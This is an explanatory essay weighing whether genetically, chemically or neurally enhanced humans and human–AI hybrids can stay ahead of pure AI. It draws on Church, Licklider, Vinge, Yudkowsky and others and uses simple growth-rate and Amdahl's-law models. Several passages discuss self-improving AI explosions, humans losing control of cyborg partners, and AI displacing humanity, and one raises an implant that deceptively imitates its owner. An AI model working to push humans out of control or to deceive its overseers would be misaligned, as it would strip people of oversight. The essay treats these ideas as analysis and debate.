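# Whether enhanced humans will outcompete pure AI systems

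## What the claim says and who has made it

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a person's abilities above the normal human range, by changing genes, taking drugs, implanting devices in the brain or working very closely with computers. Since about 1960, scientists and futurists have disagreed about how enhanced people would fare against artificial intelligence (AI) working alone. Some expect enhanced people to stay ahead, because humans start with an advantage and understand the world better. Others expect AI to overtake them, because software improves faster than bodies do and costs almost nothing to copy.

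George Church, a Harvard geneticist who helped start the Human Genome Project, sided with enhanced humans in a May 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *On the Future of Computation, Synthetic Biology, and Life with George Church* (2020). He said that natural intelligence is ahead of artificial intelligence and will stay there "for quite a ...", partly because synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, is improving faster than computing. He counted enhanced human intelligence as part of synthetic biology, so his forecast was about humans whom biologists keep enhancing, not people as they are.

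Church had also pointed to the flattening of Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, objected that Moore's law describes only hardware, while AI also gains from better algorithms and more data. Church answered that people can use the same data. He then offered what he called a compromise, that people combined with large data sets and computers would beat either people or computers alone, even if the hardware did not improve. Perry brought up chess, where teams of humans and programs had once been the strongest players, and Church thought they still were.

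The claim that natural intelligence is ahead of AI differs from the claim that a hybrid of human and computer will win. If the first is true, an enhanced person should not need the computer. The second could be true even if the computer did nearly all the work, as long as the human added something the machine lacked. Church granted that computers were already "super good" at storage, retrieval and mathematics, but he did not expect silicon to overtake biology in every category, partly because biology would be advancing too.

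He gave two further reasons. First, a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while he estimated that the computers that played Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* needed about 100 kilowatts. (He said biology had a millionfold advantage, then explained that this figure applied to copying data in DNA. His wattages give a factor of 5,000.) Second, he expected societies to prefer investing in enhanced people over artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that reasons about as well as people do in every field, because AGI would acquire rights and pose risks. He called this a guess, and said the same of his forecast that enhanced human intelligence would disrupt the world more than AI.

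### The contestants

An enhanced human is a person with abilities raised above the natural range by biology, implants or close coupling to machines. A pure AI system works without a human taking part in the task. A hybrid is a person and an AI system working as one unit, joined by a screen or an implant.

In *AI as IA*, the philosophers Erler and Müller (2025) explain that it is hard to distinguish an enhanced person from a person with a good tool. They define enhancement as technology that either improves someone's functioning beyond the normal or gives that person a capability that normal people lack. On the usual view, a calculator isn't an enhancement, because it does the multiplication for its owner without improving the owner's own arithmetic. Erler and Müller therefore use a wider term, intellectual augmentation, for anything that improves decisions and mental performance, whether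 or not it changes the person. An older term for much the same idea is intelligence amplification, which means using technology to raise human intellectual performance rather than building a separate artificial mind. Under the wider definition, almost everyone with a phone counts as augmented, so the claim about enhanced humans becomes a claim that hybrids will win.

The two main genetic techniques are embryo selection and gene editing. In embryo selection, a clinic uses DNA to score several embryos from fertility treatment, and the parents choose among them, so they are limited to what their own genes happened to produce. Gene editing, with tools such as CRISPR, changes DNA at chosen sites, so it could in principle introduce variants that neither parent carries. In *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, a mid-2010s essay in Nautilus, the physicist Stephen Hsu estimated very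 roughly that improving every relevant site at once would add about 100 standard deviations of cognitive ability, giving an IQ above 1,000. His estimate extrapolates a formula far beyond any level observed in a person, so it is weak evidence about what a living brain could do.

Drugs change the brain's chemistry. Church named caffeine, along with education, as a way people already alter their brains. Drugs work on adults, so they don't require waiting for a new generation, but their effects wear off.

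A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Invasive versions use surgically implanted electrodes, which give sharper readings but carry risks such as infection and bleeding. Non-invasive versions record from outside the skull. Erler and Müller describe paralysed patients who use such devices to control tablets, wheelchairs and robotic limbs. They also report Elon Musk's ambition to use the technology to reach "superhuman intelligence", and remark that the details of how he would do this are much less clear. Brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue grown in a laboratory, are a more speculative option. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares them with interfaces as a way for people to keep up with AI.

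People can partner with AI tools without surgery. A doctor can consult a program that suggests diagnoses, or an investor one that plans a portfolio, and then decide what to do with the advice. They can switch to a better program as soon as it is released, but anyone who wants to run that program without a human can adopt it just as quickly.

Whole brain emulation is the borderline case between enhanced humans and AI. An emulation would be a detailed copy of a particular brain, run as software. It would have a human's memories and habits of thought, but its owner could duplicate it or speed it up like any other program. Counting emulations as enhanced humans would give the human side the advantages that its opponents attribute to AI, while counting them as AI would give that side everything a human mind can do. Either choice can settle the dispute by definition, so it is clearer to treat emulations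 as a separate category and mention them whenever an argument depends on them.

### What "outcompete" can mean

One party can outcompete another by being better at tasks, by taking a larger share of paid work and resources, or by controlling what happens. A party can easily lead in one of these ways without leading in the others. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads scans more accurately than any radiologist. If the law requires a doctor's signature on every report, the radiologists may still earn most of the money, and the hospital's board, whose members can't read scans, decides whether to keep the program. A radiologist with an implant that makes her better than the program can still lose the work if the program costs a hundredth of her fee.

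Church used all of these senses. He was talking about ability when he said that natural intelligence is "ahead," and about who gets the work when he said that people will tend to use whichever kind of AGI does the job most economically. When he imagined societies leaving silicon AGI on the shelf as a museum piece, he assumed that people would be in control, since somebody has to make that choice.

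### The two arguments

Set out in full, the head start argument runs:

1. When the comparison begins, people are more able than AI systems.
2. From then on, enhancement raises human ability at least as fast as AI ability rises.
3. Therefore enhanced people stay ahead of AI systems.

The reasoning is valid. If human ability starts above AI ability on a single scale, and rises by at least as much in every later period, the gap between them never shrinks. People dispute whether these premises are true, and whether a single scale can measure two parties that are good at different things.

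The World Economic Forum's *What is intelligence amplification?* (2015) states the first premise plainly: amplification builds on an intelligence that evolved over millions of years, while AI developers try to build one from scratch. The contrast fits less well now that they train AI systems on the written record of human thought. The premise also depends on when the comparison begins, because a head start is the lead people hold at that moment. Anyone who argues from a lead that existed in 2020 has to establish it again for any later starting point.

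Church's steeper slope is a version of the second premise. The best figure he gave for it was the drop in the price of reading a human genome from $3 billion to $300, but that measures the cost of a laboratory procedure, and the premise is about how capable people become. Every's *The Case for Cyborgs* reaches the premise by predicting that language models will soon plateau, and it proposes a closer union of people and machines as the path to superintelligence. Opponents reject the premise outright. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, likens the hope to building cyborg horses as fast as racing cars before the cars arrive.

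The world-understanding argument relies on the idea of a world model, an internal representation that lets a mind or machine predict what its actions will cause. It runs:

1. People have better world models than AI systems have.
2. Enhancement multiplies this advantage.
3. AI systems cannot acquire equally good world models in any other way.
4. Therefore enhanced people act on the world more effectively than AI systems do.

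The argument depends mostly on the claim that AI cannot acquire the understanding in some other way. Without that claim, better understanding is just another head start, which lasts as long as people improve at least as fast as the machines. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that better prediction leads to better results. But a party with a slightly worse model may well get more done if it can act in ten thousand places at once.

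Church's case in 2020 rested on rates of progress, energy and social approval, and he did not argue that people understand the world better. A blog post in Discover, signed "Kyle", comes closer to arguing this. Kyle holds that people are better at abstraction, invention and imagination, that computers are better at calculation, data analysis and retrieval, and that a person with a computer is far superior to either alone. From this he predicts a "Cybernetic Singularity", a gradual blending of brain and machine, instead of a runaway AI. He supports the claim about human strengths by saying that computers could not, when he wrote, reproduce any imaginative thinking, but his argument needs a reason why no later machine could.

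William Stewart defends a similar-sounding but different thesis in *The Human Biological Advantage Over AI*, a post summarising his own paper. He claims that humans will permanently remain preeminent in one area, which he considers the most important, and grants that AI will become better than people at almost everything else. His view is compatible with AI taking most of the work.

### From Licklider to Church

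The case for partnership goes back to *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. In 1957 he tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting. He once spent several hours putting six experiments into comparable form, then needed only a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the result suggested a division of labour to him. People would set goals, form hypotheses, judge results and deal with very unlikely events, while computers would do the routine work between decisions.

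Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. He thought it wise to concede the distant future to machines alone, and claimed only a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers together would produce the main intellectual advances. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but he added that "The 15 may be 10 or 500", in effect admitting that he could not estimate the length. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reread the paper in Karpathy (2023), *Licklider 1960*, and concluded that the period of amplification may be temporary but long enough to be worth thinking through.

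Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the head-start argument its best-known form at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. The published version, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: AI, large computer networks and their users, intimate human–computer interfaces, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier route than pure AI, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He argued that building on what people already are should be easier than working out what they are and then building machines with all the same qualities.

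That argument is about which route to superhuman intelligence takes less effort. It doesn't settle who would prevail if both routes succeeded, and Vinge did not claim that amplified people would. He observed that humans can "internalize the world" and run what-ifs in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. This is close to the idea of a world model, but he did not find it reassuring. He thought that creating the means to run such simulations at much higher speeds would bring a change as radical as the one that separates people from the lower animals.

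Later writers who favoured enhancement also worried about time. In 2001 The Independent reported that the physicist Stephen Hawking recommended genetic engineering "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones". Angelica (2001) then published the wording Hawking supplied in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. There he calls the genetic route slow, since it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He considered a direct connection between brain and computer urgent. Hsu, more hopeful about genes, wrote in Nautilus that enhanced humans would drive change over the next 100 years but would be "perhaps eventually surpassed". Church's doubt that silicon would ever win in every category was thus bolder than either Licklider's or Hsu's claims.

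By June 2025 Church was less enthusiastic about enhancement. In 2020 he had said there was no particular limit to altering human brains, but in a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel, *A billion years of evolution in a single afternoon*, he said that pushing people to a new level of intelligence would be "very challenging and maybe not even urgent". He said it would be quite impactful to bring everyone up to whatever level they wanted within the range people have already shown. He still compared biotechnology favourably with electronics, though in milder terms, saying it was moving at about the speed of Moore's law or a little faster. He also said that copying a particular brain, with its 10¹⁴ synapses, would be hard in both silicon and living tissue.

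Church wanted researchers to go "very slowly" on AGI and superintelligence and to put their effort into narrower scientific systems, which excited him more than language models did. When Patel described 2040 as "post-AGI", Church said he hoped it would not be. He neither repeated nor withdrew the forecast he made in 2020, so the exchange does not show that he had changed his mind about who wins. But in 2020 he had expected the first AGI to be "at first a stunt" that might not change the world much, while in 2025 he called the step to AGI very dangerous and said nobody had quite worked out how to handle it.

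## Theory: whether a head start can last

Enhanced people can keep a head start over AI only if they improve at least as fast as it does. Otherwise AI eventually catches up, and the date can be found with a short calculation.

### A simple model

Suppose that a single number measures ability, and that each side doubles its ability at a steady pace. Let L be the human lead counted in doublings, so that L = 4 means people start out 2⁴, or 16, times as able as AI. Let dA be the number of years AI takes to double its ability, and dH the number enhanced humans take. After t years AI has gained t/dA doublings and people have gained t/dH. AI draws level once it has gained L more doublings than people have, which happens at

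t = L / (1/dA − 1/dH)

As an illustration, suppose AI capability doubles every 4 months and human capability every 10 years. AI then gains 3 doublings a year and humans gain 0.1, so a human lead shrinks by 2.9 doublings a year. A 16-fold lead (4 doublings) lasts about 1.4 years. A 1,024-fold lead (10 doublings) is 64 times larger but lasts about 3.4 years, only two years longer.

| AI doubles every | Humans double every | A 16-fold lead lasts | A 1,024-fold lead lasts |
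|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10 years | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| 4 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
| 2 years | 10 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | forever | forever |

The argument depends on how fast people and AI each improve. If people double their ability faster than AI does, the formula no longer applies and the lead grows. A treatment that made everyone four times as able, but didn't speed up later gains, would add two doublings to the lead. An AI gaining on people by 2.9 doublings a year would cancel that in about eight months.

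The model is crude, partly because it assumes that ability keeps doubling, and nothing doubles forever. If AI hits a ceiling before it catches up, the human lead survives, however fast AI was improving before that. A ceiling on human ability matters much less if people are improving slowly anyway. In the first example, if human ability stopped rising, the 16-fold lead would last 1.3 years instead of 1.4.

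The writer Kevin Kelly has asked why humans couldn't already be at the maximum of intelligence. A blog post replying to him, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, grants that intelligence must have limits and that AI's growth need not be exponential, but attributes the limits on human thought to biology. Neurons in the cortex could not be much smaller without misfiring at random, long connections across the brain are slow and take a lot of resources, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. According to the post, silicon has limits too, but they probably lie far beyond ours. Some of the biological limits would not apply to an enhanced person either. The birth canal, for example, doesn't limit the size of an implant added after birth. The noise and slowness of neurons are harder to escape, because they affect any brain made of neurons.

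The model also needs a unit of ability, and there isn't an agreed one. IQ scores rank people against each other, so "twice as intelligent" has no definite meaning. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human competence as a landscape that improving computers slowly flood. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving the foothills, and hand–eye coordination and social interaction the peaks. In this picture, people's lead differs for each kind of work, and they lost it in arithmetic decades ago. So there is no single date when computers overtake people, and what matters in practice is which skills people are still better at when someone needs them.

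Finally, the model treats the two rates as independent, although AI can help researchers design implants, interpret genes and teach people. If half of every gain in AI also raised human ability, human ability would grow by 1.6 doublings a year instead of 0.1, and the 16-fold lead would last 2.9 years. To keep the lead from shrinking, about 97 per cent of AI's gains would have to carry over to human ability. That is implausible for genes or drugs but much more plausible for someone who simply uses the AI, so hybrids need separate treatment.

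### Reasons to expect a lasting lead

In this model, Church's claim that biology is improving faster means that dH is shorter than dA. The claim is about measurable rates, so theory can't establish it.

Church also called biological intelligence "a moving target" in the Future of Life Institute interview, and said that people who expected AI to overtake everyone had assumed nobody would alter it. He is right that anyone who compares the AI of 2040 with the people of today assumes that humans won't improve. But this only shows that the rate of human improvement is above zero, and a small positive rate changes little. Church himself concluded only that moving biology "at least sows the seed of uncertainty" about whether AI would beat a hybrid.

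Church also argued that humans vary much more than computers do, since two computers built to the same design are nearly identical. An ordinary person compares poorly with the best machines, and even the best human players have lost to them at Go and *Jeopardy!*. But Church thought humans still came out ahead if the comparison was with Einstein in 1905, the year he published his papers on relativity and the quantum theory of light. If enhancement raised the average person to that level, AGI would have to meet a far higher standard than passing for a person of ordinary intelligence in conversation.

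Einstein's example is better evidence of what enhancement could reach than Hsu's extrapolation to an IQ above 1,000, because it shows that a human brain can do such work without any new biology. Enhancing many people to that level would give the human side a larger lead, but whether it would also give a faster rate of improvement depends on what those people worked on. They might speed up research into enhancement, but some of them would presumably work on AI. Church called the sameness of computers both a plus and a minus. The plus is considerable, because once one AI system matched Einstein, every copy of it would too.

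Enhancement could raise people's rate of improvement as well as their level of ability if enhanced people got better at enhancing people. *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology*, a LessWrong post whose author admits to not being an engineer, describes such a loop. Suppose everyone at Neuralink, Musk's implant company, received an implant that made them better at designing implants. They would design a better one, which would in turn help them design the next. The author suggests that genetically enhanced engineers or AI could help invent the first implant if it proves too hard for ordinary people.

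The loop's value depends on how long one cycle takes. Engineers have to design, build and test an implant, have surgeons fit it, and learn to use it before they can design the next one. If a cycle takes five years and doubles the engineers' ability, dH is five years. Against AI that doubles every 4 months, a 16-fold lead then lasts a little over 1.4 years, well short of the first cycle. To match the AI's pace, each five-year cycle would have to double the engineers' ability 15 times, an improvement of about 33,000-fold.

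Smarter engineers would shorten only the parts of the cycle that depend on thinking. If design takes one of the five years, and testing, surgery and adjustment take the other four, engineers who could design an implant instantly would still need four years per cycle. The safeguards proposed in the post would slow progress further, because they require consent at every stage and increments gradual enough that the new mind still feels like the person's own.

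AI has a feedback loop of its own. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if AI automates AI research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns, the tendency for each improvement to take more effort than the last. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three possibilities. AI might accelerate its own progress through better software alone, through better software and chip designs, or only if it also improves chip production. Software improvements can reach every running copy without surgery, so that cycle could be very short. Chip production needs factories, so its pace is much closer to that of implant engineering, which is also slowed by physical work.

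Church said in 2020 that a self-improving system already existed, but that it was a hybrid of people and fabrication labs spread around the globe. He added that it could not copy itself within a single room or even a building, whereas a human being can be copied in one room. He was right that computers depended on a vast human supply chain. Forethought's first type of explosion answers this point if returns hold up, because better software needs no new factories. Whether returns will hold up is an empirical question, and Forethought presents its answer as likely rather than certain.

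### Why software might improve faster

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, judged that if people created human-level AI, there was a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow. Their case draws on the advantages a software mind has over a brain. Its owner can speed it up with faster chips, add more hardware, copy it and edit it directly. A brain has to fit inside a skull, and training a new human expert takes decades.

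Of these advantages, editing and added hardware can raise ability, which shortens dA. Speed lets a system do the same thinking in less time. Copying multiplies the amount of work systems can do together without making any one of them more able. When quantity matters more than quality, AI could therefore take most of the work even while the best enhanced people keep a head start in ability over any single copy.

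Perry put several of these points to Church. On speed, Church replied that energy use probably mattered more. He said that bacteria and fruit flies live much faster than humans without being more successful in any sense he cared about, and that fast-growing bacteria win only when they compete directly in a stable environment. The comparison shows that speed can't make up for missing abilities. Vinge made the same point in 1993 when he asked whether a thousand years as a speeded-up dog would produce any human insight. But humans beat bacteria by doing things that bacteria can't do at any speed. If an AI system could do the same work as an enhanced person, its speed would be a clear advantage.

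Church conceded that computers seemed easier to copy than people for now, since educating a child takes decades and never reproduces the teacher. He expected that to change. People can already store data in DNA and copy it for pennies, and he thought they might have such a store embedded in their brains within a century. But having an enormous library in their brains wouldn't give them the skills of everyone who wrote it.

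In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec argued from evolution that human culture already grows outside our genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers, though it still depends on people. He expected intelligent robots to carry that culture on without us once they can build and improve themselves, at which point "our DNA will find itself out of a job". If he is right, genetic engineering is an odd way to compete, because a robot's designers can use any material that works, while a genetically engineered person still has to grow from DNA and be made of proteins and cells.

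Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), who writes about the risks of AI, expected AI to reach smarter-than-human intelligence before enhanced humans did. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he argued that it would be easier to build a 747 from scratch than to scale up a living bird or graft jet engines onto one. The brain didn't evolve to be modified, and small changes in its chemistry can cause serious disorders, so an engineer would have to understand it very well to improve it greatly. By then, someone could probably use the same understanding to build AI.

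Yudkowsky's view is the opposite of Vinge's, which is that amplification is the easier route. Both could be partly right. Starting from a working brain makes small improvements easier, because nobody has to know how the rest of it works. Yudkowsky thinks the inherited design becomes a burden when the improvements are large. He also set a high bar for what counts as an improvement. Caffeine won't make anyone much smarter than Einstein, and if an enhancement only produces people within the existing range, it may be quicker to find a very clever person who is already alive.

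Yudkowsky also worried about time, since regulators might refuse to approve experiments on people and even geniuses take years to learn their subject. But he did not claim much confidence that AI was easier or safer than augmentation, and wrote that he might change jobs if someone found a powerful enough technique. The blog post *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) reports that he now suggests human amplification as a main way out of extinction by AGI, assuming people have first managed to delay it. This is compatible with his older view, because delaying AGI lengthens dA, and the table shows how much more a slower AI helps than a larger lead.

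Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the cyborg-horse analogy on the companion website to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They grant that engineers could in principle build a horse that matches the fastest racing car, but argue that they could not have done so before racing cars existed, or at about the same time, even with a head start of up to twenty years on the first mass-market car. By their analogy, a superintelligence would outperform augmented humans by as much as the Model T would have outperformed a cyborg horse built with 1908 technology.

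The analogy is weak in several places. Horses and cars compete at one well-understood task, moving people and goods, while people and AI compete at thousands, some of which nobody knows how to measure. Horses also had no say in whether cars were built or where they could be driven, whereas people have some control over AI, at least at first. A cyborg horse gains nothing from the invention of the car, but a person can use a new AI system. The driver is therefore a better counterpart for a hybrid, and drivers benefited from cars for more than a century. Most importantly, we know only in hindsight that cars were easier to build than cyborg horses, and whether AI is similarly easier than enhancement is still in dispute.

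Yudkowsky and Soares also make an argument that doesn't depend on the example of horses. They argue that screens already put words into the brain quickly, and that keyboards and steering wheels are hard to improve on for turning decisions into action. To teach a skill faster than reading can, an implant would have to connect with a person's existing beliefs and habits, which the brain stores in a format scientists have not decoded. If scientists started to decode it, AI researchers might use the partial results before biologists could.

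A thought experiment by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which Yampolskiy quotes for another purpose, suggests why the format matters. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines a device that permanently scrambles their order. All the information still arrives, but he thinks even an infant's brain would never learn to see as well as before, because its connections depend on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Nobody has run the experiment, and it concerns one kind of wiring. If he is right, though, an implant can deliver far more data than its owner can make sense of.

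### When a hybrid wins

A hybrid of a person and an AI system can stay ahead of pure AI as AI improves, because the hybrid uses the improved AI too. Suppose an AI system alone produces value A. Adding a person changes this to A + c − k, where c is the value the person contributes and k is the value lost by including them. The hybrid beats pure AI when c is greater than k. This condition doesn't include A, so the speed of AI progress doesn't directly affect whether the hybrid wins.

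It matters indirectly, because progress in AI can change both c and k. Suppose an AI system takes ten hours to write a report and a person spends one hour checking it. The check adds a tenth to the time and is worth having if it occasionally catches a serious mistake. Now suppose the AI needs only a minute. If it has to wait during the check, it loses enough time to write 60 more reports, and a better system probably makes fewer mistakes for the person to catch. If the AI could start on other work while it waits, the delay would matter only where finishing first matters, as in trading or war. A person can also make c negative by overruling correct answers. Experiments can measure how often human–AI teams beat the AI alone.

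The delay limits how fast the whole job can go, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose 5 per cent of a 100-hour job must pass through a person, and AI does the other 95 per cent 1,000 times faster than before. The job now takes 5 hours of the person's time plus about 6 minutes of the machine's, so it is done about 20 times faster. Pure AI would do it 1,000 times faster if it could do the person's part at the same speed as the rest. To offset the difference in speed alone, the hybrid's work would have to be worth about 50 times as much.

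This is a strong argument for enhancing the person in a hybrid. If engineers make the AI another thousand times faster, the job still takes slightly over 5 hours. If they make the person twice as fast, it takes about 2.6 hours, which is 38 times faster than it originally was. So an implant or a drug could be worth far more to people who work with AI than to people who work alone. But enhancing the person doesn't stop someone else from using AI to do the job without a person.

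The gap between hybrid and pure AI also shrinks when something other than the person slows the work. If another 5 of the original 100 hours are spent waiting for cells to grow in a dish, which AI can't speed up, pure AI needs a little over 5 hours and the hybrid a little over 10. Including the person now makes the work take about twice as long, instead of 50 times as long. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* accepts that the physical world is slow enough to make explosive growth hard to achieve, although it otherwise predicts that AI will pass us easily. Other things being equal, hybrids should therefore last longest in work that involves a lot of physical waiting.

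Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks hybrids eventually fail, whatever the job. He defines AGI as a system that can learn anything any agent could efficiently learn. Humans can learn only some of those things, so a human's abilities are a subset of AGI's. Adding a human to AGI therefore adds no abilities, only drawbacks. He concludes that the human in a cyborg becomes "a useless bottleneck" as AI advances and eventually loses control, implicitly if not explicitly.

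The human adds no new kind of ability, but this follows almost entirely from the definition, which is far more demanding than Church's, which required only a system that reasons about as well as people do. The definition doesn't show that anyone will build a system that meets it, or when. It also covers what a system can learn, not how much it costs to run. A human with no new ability could still increase output, just as a second plumber with the same skills as the first gets more pipes mended. Yampolskiy's examples of things humans can't do, such as predicting whether someone smokes from a picture of their retina, are about people without computers or with simple calculators. A person with the right implant might do the same by running the same program, though the program would then be doing the work.

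His last step, from useless to removed, requires someone who would gain by removing the human and is able to do it. Competition could give firms that incentive, because those that kept slow humans in the loop would lose business to those that didn't. A patient who must agree to her own surgery is in a different position. She is included for her consent rather than her expertise, even though she is slow and the surgeon might know more about every aspect of the operation.

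Consent is central to Kitamura's model, which reaches a pessimistic conclusion about implants and a more hopeful one about lab-grown brain tissue. An implant adds machine capacity to the brain's natural capacity, Φ, and with good enough engineering there is no limit to how much it can add. Kitamura assumes that any processing that directly determines whether consent is valid must happen in the user's own brain. The machine can help, but the brain has to handle whatever passes between them, and it can't handle more than Φ. Φ therefore limits how much processing can go into authentic consent, however powerful the machine becomes.

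In the model, AI ability grows exponentially, which gives three stages. At first the natural brain is enough to keep up. Then AI passes it, and people need an implant, brain organoids or both. Later AI passes the limit for implants, and only people with organoids, alone or with an implant, can keep up. Organoids raise the limit on human ability because Kitamura counts them as part of the brain, but larger ones pose a greater risk to the user's sense of identity. Adding an implant reduces the amount of tissue the user needs.

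The ceiling limits what an implant user can authentically consent to, but Kitamura's model leaves raw processing unlimited. The user could therefore keep matching AI in capacity while authentically consenting to a shrinking share of what the implant did. Whether that counts as losing depends on how much people need to consent to. A company director can authorise a budget without checking every sum, and an implant user might similarly approve goals and leave the steps to the machine. The worry is still reasonable, because the director could be signing something she doesn't understand. But Kitamura's model depends on the stronger assumption that the thinking required for valid consent keeps growing along with AI.

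The treatment of organoids is more doubtful. If a brain can't handle an unlimited flow of information from a machine, it is hard to see why it could handle one from an ever larger mass of tissue. Kitamura avoids the problem by adding the tissue's capacity to the brain's own, as though the two worked as a single brain from the start. One could as easily count a well-integrated chip as part of the brain, which would remove the ceiling on implants. The model also has no rate of improvement for enhancement, as Kitamura acknowledges. Tissue without an upper limit can eventually match any given level of AI, but to keep up it would have to grow as fast as AI improves.

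### Whole brain emulation

Most of these limits come from the human's biological brain, which whole brain emulation would replace. If the person responsible for 5 per cent of a job were an emulation running 1,000 times faster, the whole job would run 1,000 times faster. Some tasks that Yampolskiy counts as impossible for humans would also become possible, since he proposes to identify tasks that people can't learn by showing that learning them would take longer than a 120-year life.

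Emulation may arrive after AI, however. Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 chapter that simulating a brain's untidy biology takes far more computing power than the brain itself has. By the time scientists could scan a brain in such detail, they would also have had years of excellent images of neural circuits. To improve the emulation rather than just speed it up, they would need to understand how the brain produces intelligence. With that much computing power and knowledge, he thought, someone would already have built AI. The argument is strongest against improved emulations, because an unimproved copy requires a good scan and a big computer but less understanding of why it works.

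Even if emulations came first, they might have to compete with AI later. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of routes to superintelligence, describes this as a possible second transition that would probably be less explosive, because by then emulations would be numerous and fast compared with the new AI. Emulations would therefore have a head start, and the formula would apply to them too. Their doubling time could be much shorter than that of biological people, since they would benefit from better chips, as AI does.

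Emulating a brain would not automatically improve its design. An exact emulation copies the brain's noise and redundancy along with its abilities, so it uses a lot of computing power on work that a purpose-built program could skip. On equal hardware, the program should get more done. An emulation's owner could edit out the waste, and perhaps the sleepiness and the fear of death, but each edit would move it further from the original person and closer to the AI it was competing with.

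That makes it unclear who would have won. The philosopher Susan Schneider describes a thought experiment about a gradual version in an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*. In 2040, a customer visits a shop that sells brain enhancements and considers a bundle called "Merge", which moves all her mental functions to the cloud over five years. If it works as advertised, something with her memories will think faster than any human could, but it is unclear whether she will have survived.

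*How humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology* argues that a gradual change preserves the person, while scanning a brain and running the result creates a second person. To check that someone has moved into an implant, the post proposes sedating the biological brain and asking the implant how it feels. If the experience has barely changed, the post considers the original brain no longer necessary. But an implant that only imitated its owner could give the same answer, and the post raises the possibility of a parasitic implant that does this.

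Even if the test worked, whether enhanced humans had won would depend on who counts as human. According to the post, a person whose mind has moved from a brain to a robot "is now an AI". By that definition, the implant loop ends with AI winning, although that AI would have begun as human minds. If the result counts as human because of its memories and history, a version of Church's forecast would hold, but not the biological one he made. Moravec left the choice open, writing in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* that humanity would have produced a worthy successor or transformed itself into something quite new, depending on one's point of view.

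## Theory and tests: whether people understand the world better than AI

Some writers think the body gives people their advantage over AI, and a person whose mind moved into a computer would leave that body behind. Evolution shaped human senses and hands for the physical world. People also have skills they can't put into words, know particular places and people from living among them, and suffer when they get things wrong. Any of these might give people a better world model than an AI system has, and so help them predict the effects of their actions more accurately.

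### Bodies, skills and stakes

Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that some tasks most people find easy, such as walking across a crowded room, are hard for robots, while some that people find hard, such as chess, are comparatively easy to program. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to evolution, which gave people a talent for walking because it mattered for survival, but not for chess, which didn't.

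LeCun, one of the co-authors, also argues from the amount of data a child takes in. He is criticising large language models, AI systems that learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says a person would need half a million years to read the text used to train such a model, while a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours. The child makes up the difference through sight. If each of the roughly two million nerve fibres from the eyes carries one byte a second, they deliver about 115 trillion bytes in 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds), roughly as much as 30 trillion pieces of text of four characters each. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun argued at a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns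 from all the text online.

Counting bytes probably exaggerates the child's advantage. Most of what the eyes send is nearly the same from one second to the next, whereas text holds what people thought worth writing down. Children born blind miss almost all of this data and still grow up understanding the world. AI developers can also train their systems on video, so the argument applies to learning from text, not to machines in general.

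Some knowledge is hard to learn from text because nobody can write it down. People who can ride a bicycle usually can't explain how they keep their balance, and a beginner who has read a good description will still fall off. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. LeCun made a similar point to Gamble in *AI for the Real World*, saying that much of human knowledge and thought "has nothing to do with language".

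But people learn to cycle by practising, which machines can also do. In the Gresham College lecture *Born Supremacy*, Jones (2026) accepts that machines can acquire motor skills by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. He thinks the meaning of mastery, including the struggle and the pride, remains distinctively human. That meaning matters a great deal to cyclists, but it doesn't make them ride faster.

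Jones calls human thinking "inhabited intelligence", meaning that it can't be separated from a person's body, memories, emotions and community. He points out that brains and language models both work partly by making predictions and correcting their errors. But he argues that people, unlike models, predict to survive and look after each other, so they are vulnerable when they are wrong. This gives people a reason to care about accuracy, but it doesn't always make them accurate. An investor who stands to lose her savings may panic and sell at the worst moment, when someone with nothing at stake would have judged better.

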